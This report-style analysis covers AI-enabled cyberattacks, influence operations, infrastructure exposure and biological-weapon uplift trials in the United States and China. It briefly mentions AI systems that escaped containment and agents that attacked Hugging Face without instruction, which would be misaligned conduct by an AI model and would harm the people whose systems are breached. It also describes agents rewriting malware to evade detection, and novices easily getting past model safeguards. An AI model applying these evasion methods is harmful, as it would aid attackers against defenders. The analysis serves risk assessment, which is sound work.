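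This score helps a developer decide which accounts to investigate first, but it does not measure damage. Because the points are added together, someone who has written working malware but never used it can still get a high score. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts they knew enough about to analyse, and they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Models were already getting good at spreading through the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, but few of the attackers Anthropic caught were using them for this. Of the 832 accounts, 560 had used a model to write malware, but only 54 had used one to spread from machine to machine inside a victim's network.

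### State and criminal hackers in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The most serious for any government was a Russian espionage operation, which Anthropic links to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. It also targeted people connected to American foreign policy. The hackers copied mail from at least eight organisations and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system.

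AI agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware and, when one had, rewrote the malware until it was undetected again. Attackers normally have to spend time and money each time defenders learn to recognise a tool, but here a model did the extra work. Anthropic's account has some outside support, because Microsoft had described in July 2026 how the group infected hotel guests' devices through the Wi-Fi. However, the evidence for how the group used Claude comes from Anthropic.

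The same report includes an operation with victims in China. Anthropic traced it to Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, two of whom were undergraduates. Their AI agents searched around the clock for flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible zero-day vulnerabilities in a month. The group targeted about fifty organisations, including foreign governments, but Anthropic says all of the group's hands-on intrusions were against victims in China. Anthropic calls this espionage, partly because the group also collected material that would interest Chinese intelligence. It is unclear why a group working for the Chinese state would break into organisations in its own country.

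AI mainly helped criminals work faster. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all the work. At an airline, the affiliates reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also claimed that they could control the electric-car chargers that an energy company had installed in customers' homes, though there is no other evidence of this. If the claim is true and there are enough chargers, switching them all at once could strain the local grid, making the breach a problem for the state as well as the company.

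The best evidence that AI makes attackers more capable is the case of a lone French-speaking activist who used stolen access to Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a searchable site that exposed people affiliated with one political movement. Anthropic thinks a campaign of this size would previously have required a team.

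Google also investigates break-ins at other companies, so it sees a different part of the problem. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the company's investigators believed an attacker had developed with AI. They inferred this from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The exploit got past the second step of a login but required a valid password. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, and Google may have stopped them before they started.

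By November, Google had found a system called exploit_agent on a server that an attacker had left exposed. Chris Matthews (2026) explains in Newsweek's *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that exploit_agent studied new software updates to work out which flaws they fixed, then attacked computers whose owners had not yet installed them. This makes it more dangerous to delay installing a fix after its release. Hackers had used another AI system, CAIRN, to break into targets including American aerospace organisations. Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked, and said that some AI-written exploits had failed.

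Ordinary defences still stop some of these attacks. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes an agent, built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that looked for new targets by itself when an exploit failed. When login checks blocked the agent, its operator went back to conventional manual hacking. Such cases are useful evidence of how agents cope with resistance, which most published tests leave out.

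The grades below apply the three questions to the main cases.

| Case | Evidence that AI was used | Did AI matter? | Threat to a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign, 2025 | Strong: developer's logs | Probably, for scale | Possible: government agencies were among the victims, but their losses are unknown |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | Strong: developer's logs | Yes, for evading detection and handling many targets | Clear for Ukraine, limited for the United States |
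| Changsha group | Strong: developer's logs | Probably, for finding flaws | Not shown for China |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Strong: developer's logs | Yes, for speed | Low, unless the claim about chargers is true |
| Criminals' zero-day exploit | Moderate: style of the code | Probably, for finding the flaw | None known |
| CAIRN intrusions | Fairly strong: Google's investigators observed the tool | Unknown | Unknown, but aerospace companies may hold defence secrets |

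None of these cases comes close to a blackout or a disabled army. Most were thefts of information, which can do lasting harm to a country's security but give little evidence about AI-enabled sabotage. The best models could also do more than these cases show. In Anthropic's cases, the hackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos-class models. Safeguards and restricted access may have prevented such activity, or Anthropic may have missed some.

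### Influence operations and their reach

An influence operation is a campaign to change what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. Researchers often grade these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, whose six categories run from posts that stay within one community on one platform to content that spreads far more widely. Anthropic described nine such operations in its September report and gave a category to eight of them. It placed one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three, one in Category Four and none in the top two.

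The campaign that reached Category Four promoted Russian interests in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce material for a local radio station, which broadcast it every day. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had founded the station. By contrast, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with nearly 9,000 articles in some 20 languages, partly for American readers, but attracted little attention. AI made the articles cheap to produce, but the agency still lacked an audience.

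Other developers have reported similar findings. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The difference seemed to depend on how popular the posting account was. Google also found in May that AI had not given influence operations any breakthrough capability.

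The campaigns aimed at Americans were no more successful. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One blamed new data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs. OpenAI found no evidence that the first had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts, and it put the second in Category One. OpenAI has an interest in linking its critics to a foreign government, because it needs data centres and the second group was connected to accounts that were probably spreading false claims about the company. It did acknowledge that public concern about energy prices was real.

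These low grades are only partly reassuring. Developers often close accounts before a campaign finds an audience, so some campaigns might otherwise have spread further. And the scale measures how far content travels, not whether it changes anyone's mind. An operator whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament. An operation like that could affect policy by persuading a few dozen people.

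### Who gets to see an attack

A developer can see only what people do with its own models. OpenAI learned about a large Chinese operation because a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about it. The reports described "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The same user had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Later status reports suggested the campaign went ahead anyway. Much of the wider effort ran on models installed on the operators' own machines, where OpenAI could not have seen it.

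Open-weight models leave the same gap in the record for everyone. Anthropic could discover and stop the 2025 espionage campaign only because the hackers used its closed model, according to Just Security. Outsiders sometimes catch attackers who use other models, often because the attackers were careless, as with the exposed server that Google found. Skilled attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines are the least likely to appear in the record, and they may be among the most dangerous.

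Victims are another missing source. A company that has lost data may keep quiet to avoid lawsuits or embarrassing its customers, and a government may not want a rival to know what it has noticed. Without their accounts, investigators often have to rely on what attackers say they stole. OpenAI warns about this in its fraud reports, where its main evidence of losses is what scammers typed into ChatGPT.

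These gaps make the record too small, but other biases make it look more alarming than typical misuse. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, and their counts can combine different kinds of incidents. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* lists seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, including a campaign against Taiwan, but it counts deliberate attacks together with cases in which AI systems escaped containment. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, should be counted separately because nobody had told the agents responsible to attack it. An assessor can therefore use the record to show that a kind of attack is possible, but not to estimate its likelihood by dividing the number of cases by the number of months.

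Each government also publicises its rival's attacks and keeps its own secret, since it has no similar incentive to disclose them. Three security agencies made the American accusation of distillation in a joint advisory, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. In April 2025, police in the Chinese city of Harbin accused three people of hacking the Asian Winter Games and said they worked for the US National Security Agency. AI also makes such accusations harder to check, so a government could blame the wrong attacker in a crisis. Anthropic no longer considers an attack's sophistication a reliable sign of who carried it out.

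Most of these reports come from American companies, which affects what they can see of attacks on China. An American intelligence agency would have little reason to run a secret operation from an ordinary account that an AI developer's investigators monitor, so the lack of American operations in the reports is weak evidence that none exist. Chinese security companies protect Chinese networks and are better placed to notice attacks on them, but like the American companies, they want to win customers and have to consider their government. Their accusations deserve the same scrutiny that Murray gave Anthropic's, beginning with whether they explain what the AI did and publish indicators that outsiders can check.

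## Judging how exposed each country's infrastructure is

Most recorded attackers broke into a computer and copied data, but harming a country takes much more than that. A country's exposure depends on how far an intrusion could grow into national damage. That depends largely on factors that have little to do with AI, such as who runs the water systems, how old the equipment is and how long repairs would take.

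### From one break-in to national damage

Suppose that hackers attack a water company serving a mid-sized city, starting the way Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, usually does. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* describes the group's usual approach. CISA, the American government's civilian cyber defence agency, issued this advisory in February 2024 with the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA).

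The hackers find an administrator's password on a firewall that is missing a security fix. They log in as an employee would, copy the file of everyone's scrambled passwords, and unscramble them on their own machines. They now control the office network and can read every email and bill, but they have not disrupted the water supply.

To stop service, attackers have to reach the control system, the computers that run the pumps and valves. Careful companies separate these computers from the office network and give them different passwords, but other companies don't. CISA reports that Volt Typhoon has tried logging in to control equipment with manufacturers' default passwords.

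Hackers who get into a plant's control systems then need to study the plant before they can damage it. They may be able to open a valve without knowing which valve matters, and plants have alarms, mechanical limits and staff who can work the pumps by hand. A financial attack needs fewer steps, because a bank depends on its records and an attacker who locks or alters them has already done harm. Occasionally the victim causes the disruption, as in 2021, when criminals got into Colonial Pipeline's office computers and the company shut down a pipeline that carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast.

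An attack that cuts off one city's water is a local emergency. It causes national damage only if it spreads to other operators or hits many at once, which depends on how much their systems have in common. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of stopping each of 50 utilities. If they all use different equipment and the attempts are independent, about five will fail, and the chance that 20 or more fail is less than one in ten million. If all 50 use the same control software, and the only obstacle is finding a flaw in it, there is a 10% chance that all 50 fail together. The average number of failures is five in both cases, but the risk of national damage is significant only when the utilities share software.

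Finally, the disruption has to last long enough to matter, and how long that is depends on when it happens. *China's Hackers Are Expanding Their Strategic Objectives* (Sebenius, 2023) reports that the Pentagon judged in 2023 that China could disrupt a natural gas pipeline for "days to weeks". In *Red Kraken*, a wargame by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), even three days could matter if troops and munitions had to pass through the affected ports. In a quiet month, a three-day disruption might only delay deliveries.

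### American utilities and the hackers inside them

The 2024 advisory is the most important public document on American exposure. The agencies confirmed that Volt Typhoon had broken into the office networks of several communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and they saw signs that it had stayed in some for at least five years. They judged with high confidence that the group wanted to reach control systems and disrupt them in a crisis, because it kept its stolen passwords up to date but showed little interest in the victims' other data. They described only one confirmed case in which the hackers had reached a control system, and no disruption.

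The group's purpose is inferred from its behaviour. Microsoft, which exposed the group in May 2023, had only medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia (Bamber and Shelley, *Major Cyber Incident*, 2026). China denies any involvement. Agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand joined the advisory, but it relies on what American investigators found at American victims, so their signatures add less independent support than they appear to.

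Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, found that during 2025 Volt Typhoon began interacting directly with devices connected to control networks and stealing sensor data, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. A saboteur would need to study the systems in this way. In October 2026, Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecom company Lumen, said it had notified hundreds of the group's victims, including water, energy, rail and emergency services, but that count doesn't measure how many of them the hackers could shut down.

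Volt Typhoon is also hard to trace. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, explains that the group routes its attacks through chains of other people's hacked routers and office equipment, and can build a new chain in under two minutes. A power company can't secure those devices because it doesn't own them. American authorities broke up an earlier network that the group used, but only after nearly two years of activity, according to Lawfare, a legal and security publication. An advisory from CISA and foreign partners in April 2026 covered similar networks, one of which had infected more than 200,000 devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

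According to CISA, Volt Typhoon rarely uses malicious software once it is inside a network and mostly relies on stolen passwords. Somebody would therefore probably have to log in again and sabotage each site by hand. That is more work than is implied by "digital booby traps", a popular description of the group's access that Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, repeats in *Typhoons in Cyberspace* (2025). If the sabotage took one expert four hours per site, hitting 300 sites in a single eight-hour night would require 150 experts. China may have that many, but people who know how to damage a water plant are much scarcer than people who can break into an office network. AI agents that could do this work would remove a constraint on a large attack, although no public case shows them doing it.

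Salt Typhoon, the other well-known Chinese campaign, is espionage. Its hackers got into telephone and internet companies, which allowed them to follow people's communications and movements. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), written with agencies from a dozen other countries, reports that the hackers had considerable success with flaws that were already public, one from 2018. The agencies had seen no zero-day attacks, but they called the hackers' methods of entry "a critical information gap", so they may have missed some. The advisory does not establish that the group planned to disrupt anything, though someone who controls a telephone company's main routers could presumably switch them off. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* argued in May 2026 that the United States still couldn't be confident that the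 group was gone.

Known flaws matter more to an assessment of exposure than who exploits them, because hackers from any country could use the same flaws. Martin points out that the Salt Typhoon hackers exploited outdated Western equipment, yet Congress responded by funding a $3 billion programme to replace Chinese equipment.

Companies leave them in place partly because a utility bears the whole cost of new equipment or a backup control room, but only part of the cost of a blackout. According to Martin, who saw no sign of the United States following, Britain has made security upgrades compulsory for telecommunications companies at the industry's request. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), likewise blames poorly secured products, underinvestment and unsteady government policy.

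Small operators are in the worst position. CISA found that some of Volt Typhoon's victims were small organisations that had little security but provided critical services to larger organisations or important places. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, says that several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove the group, but that water companies probably never will. Dragos sells that kind of help, but Lee's claim is consistent with CISA's finding. Government support has also shrunk. CFR reported in March 2026 that CISA had lost money and staff while the administration was rolling back security requirements for infrastructure operators. FDD, another Washington think tank, says that a federal programme that helps states and towns pay for security ran out of funding on 30 September.

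Intrusions have continued. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) cites court records, made public in August 2026, that describe a years-long campaign against the Department of Energy and power companies. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that American officials said in December they believed hackers had used an AI-powered framework called ARTEX in intrusions involving systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. Those are government offices, so the case is limited evidence about power or water, but it does connect AI with the kind of access that previously depended on human hackers.

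### China's software, data and central control

There is less public evidence about break-ins at Chinese utilities, so an assessment of China has to rely more on how its systems work. Chinese finance, energy, government and health care heavily use open-source software (whose code anyone can read and reuse) and general-purpose operating systems. Mythos Preview found many serious flaws in such software. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, concluded that China's exclusion from Project Glasswing would leave these sectors exposed for longer. In their view, Western companies could use the model to find flaws and share what they learned, while Chinese companies would have to find and fix the same flaws alone, with too few specialists.

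This is only partly right. When the maintainers of an open-source program publish a fix, a bank in Shanghai can install it on the same day as a bank in New York. China therefore gets much of the benefit of Glasswing's open-source work without being a member, and most small American utilities are not members either. China's main disadvantage is in software used mostly by Chinese organisations. Glasswing's partners have little reason to check that software for flaws, while a foreign intelligence agency with a similar model has a strong reason to look for them.

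Chinese defenders' disadvantage has also shrunk. Anthropic extended Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries in June 2026, but does not officially offer Claude in China. Chinese defenders got a comparable model in November, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, about seven months after Glasswing began. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes security companies and universities building their own AI agents in the meantime, though it is weak evidence of how well these worked. Seven months without such a model would still leave a backlog of vulnerabilities to find, and attackers can download Kimi K3.1 Pro too.

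China's second weakness is that a few companies hold a great deal of information about almost everyone. Many apps require a phone number tied to a national identity number, and the largest combine payments, government services and private messages. A thief who broke into one of the largest apps could learn where officials live, whom they talk to and what they buy. That harm would be hard to undo, because people can't easily change their identities or their pasts. An attack that stopped payments would be easier to reverse but would affect people across the country within minutes.

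Concentration can also help defenders. A giant company can afford a security team that a rural water company cannot, and it has fewer systems to guard than thousands of separate operators have between them. American water supplies, by contrast, present many easy targets that each serve relatively few people. A Chinese researcher who uses the pseudonym Wen'an told a technology magazine that the flaws Anthropic had published could not empty anyone's Alipay account or expose their WeChat messages. Wen'an worried more that AI would let unskilled people attempt attacks.

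State control both reduces and increases China's exposure. Chinese law requires companies to report newly found flaws to the state, according to CSIS. The government could use these reports to warn operators early, and it could presumably order them to install fixes, which Washington has mostly left to companies. But the government also runs hacking operations that need unfixed flaws, so it has a reason to keep some secret and leave Chinese operators exposed. Its collection of flaws would also be valuable to foreign spies. The state helped create the concentration of personal data by requiring social media platforms to check users' real names.

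Beijing's idea of an attack on the country is also broader than Washington's. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI could produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, and he put the threat to political and ideological security first among six dangers. He also named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Alexander Martin notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

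### The National Time Service Center

China's most detailed recent accusation concerns the institute in Xi'an that keeps the country's standard time. The computers in a power grid, telephone network or stock exchange need to agree very precisely on the time. The Ministry of State Security says a failure at the institute could disrupt communications and finance, cut off electricity and paralyse transport (Cui, 2025, *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*). Such a shared dependency would let one attack affect many operators, though the ministry has an interest in describing the worst case.

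In October 2025 the ministry accused the NSA of a campaign that began in 2022. The NSA allegedly started by stealing information from staff members' phones through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service. According to City News Service, the attackers had used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers by April 2023. Between August 2023 and June 2024 they allegedly used 42 specialised tools to explore its networks and try to reach its high-precision timing system, so that they could "paralyze" it later. The ministry says it blocked the attacks.

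The evidence for China's accusation is better than some early reports suggested. In its post on the social network WeChat, the ministry claimed to have evidence but did not include it (Fortune, 2025). But China's national computer emergency response team did publish a technical analysis, and The Record corrected its article *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* to say so. No ally of China and no private company has supported the accusation. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny it, as would be expected whether or not the accusation were true.

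Even if the account is accurate, it describes an intrusion into office computers and an attempt to reach the critical system, which is about as far as most known Volt Typhoon intrusions had gone by 2024. The claim about purpose is again an inference. The Record adds that the timing service has military uses, and many governments would therefore regard spying on it as normal. The same applies to Northwestern Polytechnical University, a centre of military research that China said in 2022 the NSA had hacked. It may also apply to the earthquake monitors that China said Americans had hacked in 2023, because their data can reveal underground nuclear tests.

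The Volt Typhoon case is stronger, mainly because several companies have investigated the group independently. That doesn't mean China is less exposed to American hacking than the United States is to Chinese hacking, because skilled intruders leave little evidence for anyone to publish. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed that American surveillance was far more extensive than Beijing had realised. Ciaran Martin still considered the United States the most capable cyber power in 2025, although CSIS now treats the two countries as equals.

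Each government dismisses the other's account. In August 2026, after American authorities seized web domains that they said Chinese state hackers had used, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the announcement "lacks evidence" and brought up the time centre again (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*).

The time centre also gives some reason to doubt the usual view that American systems are sturdier. The Record describes the alleged target as a ground-based backup to China's satellite navigation. American networks take much of their timing from GPS satellites, and FDD argued in September 2026 that the United States still needed a backup for GPS.

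### Finding flaws and fixing them

Both countries' exposure depends on whether defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers can use them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) shows that checking and fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. By 22 May 2026, the AI model Mythos Preview had found 6,202 flaws in open-source software that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and agreed that 1,094 were that serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75.

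Those numbers come from the first weeks of the project, when most deadlines had not yet passed, and Anthropic thinks its count missed some fixes. Still, fixes were slow, taking two weeks on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Organisations with paid staff did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and Anthropic's business customers used a weaker model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

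A published fix doesn't protect a system until the operator installs it. Power stations and factories use equipment for decades and can't easily stop it for an update, as the security company Nozomi Networks points out in CX Today's *Nozomi Networks Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*. Meanwhile, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, and Google has already found an AI system that reads updates for this purpose.

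Faster attacks do the most to erode the advantage of well-run organisations, which install fixes quickly. Suppose attackers need five days to turn a published fix into an attack, and AI reduces this to one. A company that installs fixes after seven days would be exposed for six days instead of two, three times as long. A company that installs them after 60 days would be exposed for 59 days instead of 55, which is hardly worse. Neglected organisations were already easy targets, and the greater danger for them is that AI lets more people attack.

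One argument that AI will eventually favour defenders is that they can search for flaws first. A software company can search its own source code before it sells the product, and each flaw it removes is gone for every customer, which leaves attackers fewer to find. Ferren and colleagues agree that AI can strengthen software at scale, but think it currently finds and exploits flaws faster than defenders can fix them. The American Security Project, a think tank that wants more federal spending on AI defences, argues that infrastructure operators could gain a lasting advantage if they act now. It notes that cloud services let even small rural operators buy computing power at competitive prices. A small utility could get better security that way, but if hundreds used the same service, a single flaw could affect them all.

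The opposing case is that attackers can act before operators install a fix, and that some operators never install it. The Salt Typhoon hackers were still exploiting a flaw seven years after it became public. Fixes also don't stop an intruder who is already inside and uses a valid password, as Volt Typhoon does. To remove such an intruder, an operator has to notice odd behaviour by an apparently ordinary user and then change every password that might have leaked. AI could help with that too, but only for organisations that keep login records and have someone to read them.

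The two arguments are compatible because they apply to different organisations. Browsers, phones and large cloud services will probably become harder to attack, since their makers can find flaws early and send fixes to users automatically. Old control systems at underfunded utilities could be easier to attack for years, so neither country can judge its exposure by the security of its best companies.

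### Damage so far

States have done less damage than their access might suggest. Ciaran Martin observes that the serious disruption to Western infrastructure in the 2020s came from criminals based in Russia, while the main hostile states mostly held back. He describes a 2019 attack that deprived English police of about half of their forensic capacity, and another that crippled the British Library's basic services for months. China had no history of attacks that stopped networks from working.

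A state could cause more disruption than these criminal gangs have, because it has more people and more patience. Criminals usually want the victim to recover after paying, whereas a saboteur has no reason to help the victim recover. Countries have absorbed these failures one at a time, but nobody knows how well the United States or China would cope with dozens or hundreds at once, when the same few repair specialists would be needed everywhere. Most of this record is Western, so we can infer little from it about how quickly Chinese operators recover.

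| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest points | Small utilities, especially water companies, and outdated telephone equipment | Widely used open-source software, and a few apps that hold data on most of the population |
| Likely pattern of harm | Many local failures, which become national if they happen together | One failure or theft that affects much of the country at once |
| Evidence of a rival's access | Strong for office networks, limited for control systems | One published technical analysis, with no outside support |
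| Early help from Glasswing | Direct for large companies, indirect for small ones | None directly, but public fixes to open-source software |
| Government's power to force improvements | Weak, with requirements being cut back | Strong, but the state also has reasons to keep flaws secret |
| Largest unknown | How many control systems intruders can already reach | How many intrusions have gone unnoticed or unpublished |

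## Assessing AI help with biological weapons

Most attacks on infrastructure would harm one country, but a contagious disease could spread to both, whichever one the attacker meant to hurt. An outbreak that began in Chicago could reach Shanghai by air within a day. The first known outbreak of COVID-19 was in Wuhan, and within three years the disease had killed more than a million Americans. Analysts therefore treat a contagious pathogen as the clearest example of an AI-enabled attack that could harm both the United States and China.

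A government that released a pathogen capable of causing an epidemic would endanger its own people, unless it had secretly prepared a vaccine that worked. A cult that wants to kill as many people as possible has no such reason to hold back. Some biological weapons, such as anthrax and toxins, pose much less danger to the attacker's own population because they can kill the people exposed to them but don't cause epidemics.

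### What an attacker would have to do

An attacker has to plan the attack, acquire a pathogen or the means to make one, produce enough of the pathogen, and release it so that people become infected. Failure at any stage can end the attempt.

Planning an attack is mostly reading and reasoning, which language models do well. Acquisition depends more on money, contacts and getting past controls. Production depends most on hands-on skill, much of it tacit knowledge that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. For example, an experienced biologist can see that cells look unhealthy or keep a sample free of contamination without thinking about it. Release also takes practical skill.

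The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. Advice from a good AI model might have helped the cult, but nobody can tell whether it failed for lack of advice.

AI would help different attackers in different ways. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, argues that people working alone gain information and troubleshooting advice but still lack practical skill. Organised groups can divide the work and act on the same advice. Insiders, such as laboratory employees, already have access that no model could give them. States gain less in relative terms because they start with experts and equipment, but a small improvement to a capable programme could matter more than a large improvement to an amateur's efforts. According to the US intelligence community's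 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, several states probably still have offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

### Chatbots and biological design tools

A chatbot such as Claude or Kimi answers questions in ordinary language and can explain a published method to someone who doesn't understand it. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences, which specialists use to propose or evaluate new sequences. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests, treats the two as separate concerns. The main worry about chatbots is that they bring existing knowledge to more people, while for design tools it is that they could help experts make a pathogen more dangerous than any in nature. In the Brookings collection, Chan singles out tools for designing proteins and modified viruses as especially risky for this reason.

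A design is only a prediction until somebody makes and tests it. Design tools have also been difficult for non-specialists to use, but that obstacle is shrinking. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that AI agents can increasingly run some of these tools by themselves. GovAI expects this to give more people access and to let experts try far more designs. An assessment that tests a chatbot without these tools may therefore miss part of what the chatbot can do.

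### Tests of knowledge and planning

Exams provide the weakest evidence. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical questions about laboratory problems, expert virologists average about 22%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a score of about 30% for a model released in 2024, and Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Models now score so far above experts that further gains on this exam add little evidence about danger.

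Tests of AI agents come closer to real work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gave eight frontier models computing tools and practical tasks in molecular biology, such as designing DNA and programming a laboratory robot. The models matched or beat human experts, whose scores came from 175 hours of work. A related test measured whether a model could design DNA that gets past suppliers' safety checks. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. But a high score doesn't always mean that a design would work. Anthropic plans to retire the second test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would function.

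Planning exercises test how much a model helps a human user. In a 2024 RAND study that policymakers often cited, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with a language model and the web and others with the web alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports no significant difference between the two groups' plans (p = 0.64). With only 15 teams, the study could have missed a real effect, and the models it tested are long out of date, so it is poor evidence about 2026 models.

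AI helped more in later planning trials. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, plans that participants wrote with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as plans written without AI. Plans written with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. These trials were small, and experts graded the written plans rather than any real-world results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest computer-based trial. In it, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, some using several language models and the internet and others using the internet alone. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the novices look better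 than they were.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than when novices used them. Many participants didn't know how to get the best answer, or didn't recognise it when they had it. Safeguards hardly slowed them down, since about 90% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared novices who planned the reconstruction of a virus using the American developer's own Beam model with novices who used Kimi K3, a Chinese model made by Moonshot. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable one should contain. Reflection concluded that neither model offered novices material uplift. That conclusion seems stronger than the evidence for it, because the trial was small, one participant's unusual score distorted the result, and comparing two models can't show how much either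 adds to an internet search.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Laboratory trials provide the best evidence because participants have to make something work, but the early trials were very small. An Anthropic trial with eight participants found no evidence that AI helped. In a separate pilot with ten participants, the five with access to AI tended to do better, but the group was too small to support a conclusion.

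*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

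For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a well-stocked laboratory on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. The staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and the graders didn't know which group had produced each sample.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help most with growing cells. 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at this, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group typically finished about six days sooner. AI helped less with assembling DNA, partly because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. At 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the internet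 group got that far, even though the AI group was no more likely to complete all three core tasks.

Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Plausible values ranged from 0.74 (which would mean AI made success less likely) to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

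So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The common summary, that the trial found AI doesn't help novices, is therefore too strong. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the trial's companion survey, in which experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. The tasks turned out to be harder, and the models less helpful, than they had expected.

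| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Written attack plans, AI and web against web alone | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer tasks, AI and internet against internet alone | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Reflection, 2026 | A small group of novices | Written plans, Beam against Kimi K3 | No material uplift reported from either |
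| Laboratory pilot, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory work, AI against no AI | AI group tended to do better, but too few people |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work, AI and internet against internet alone | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core tasks |

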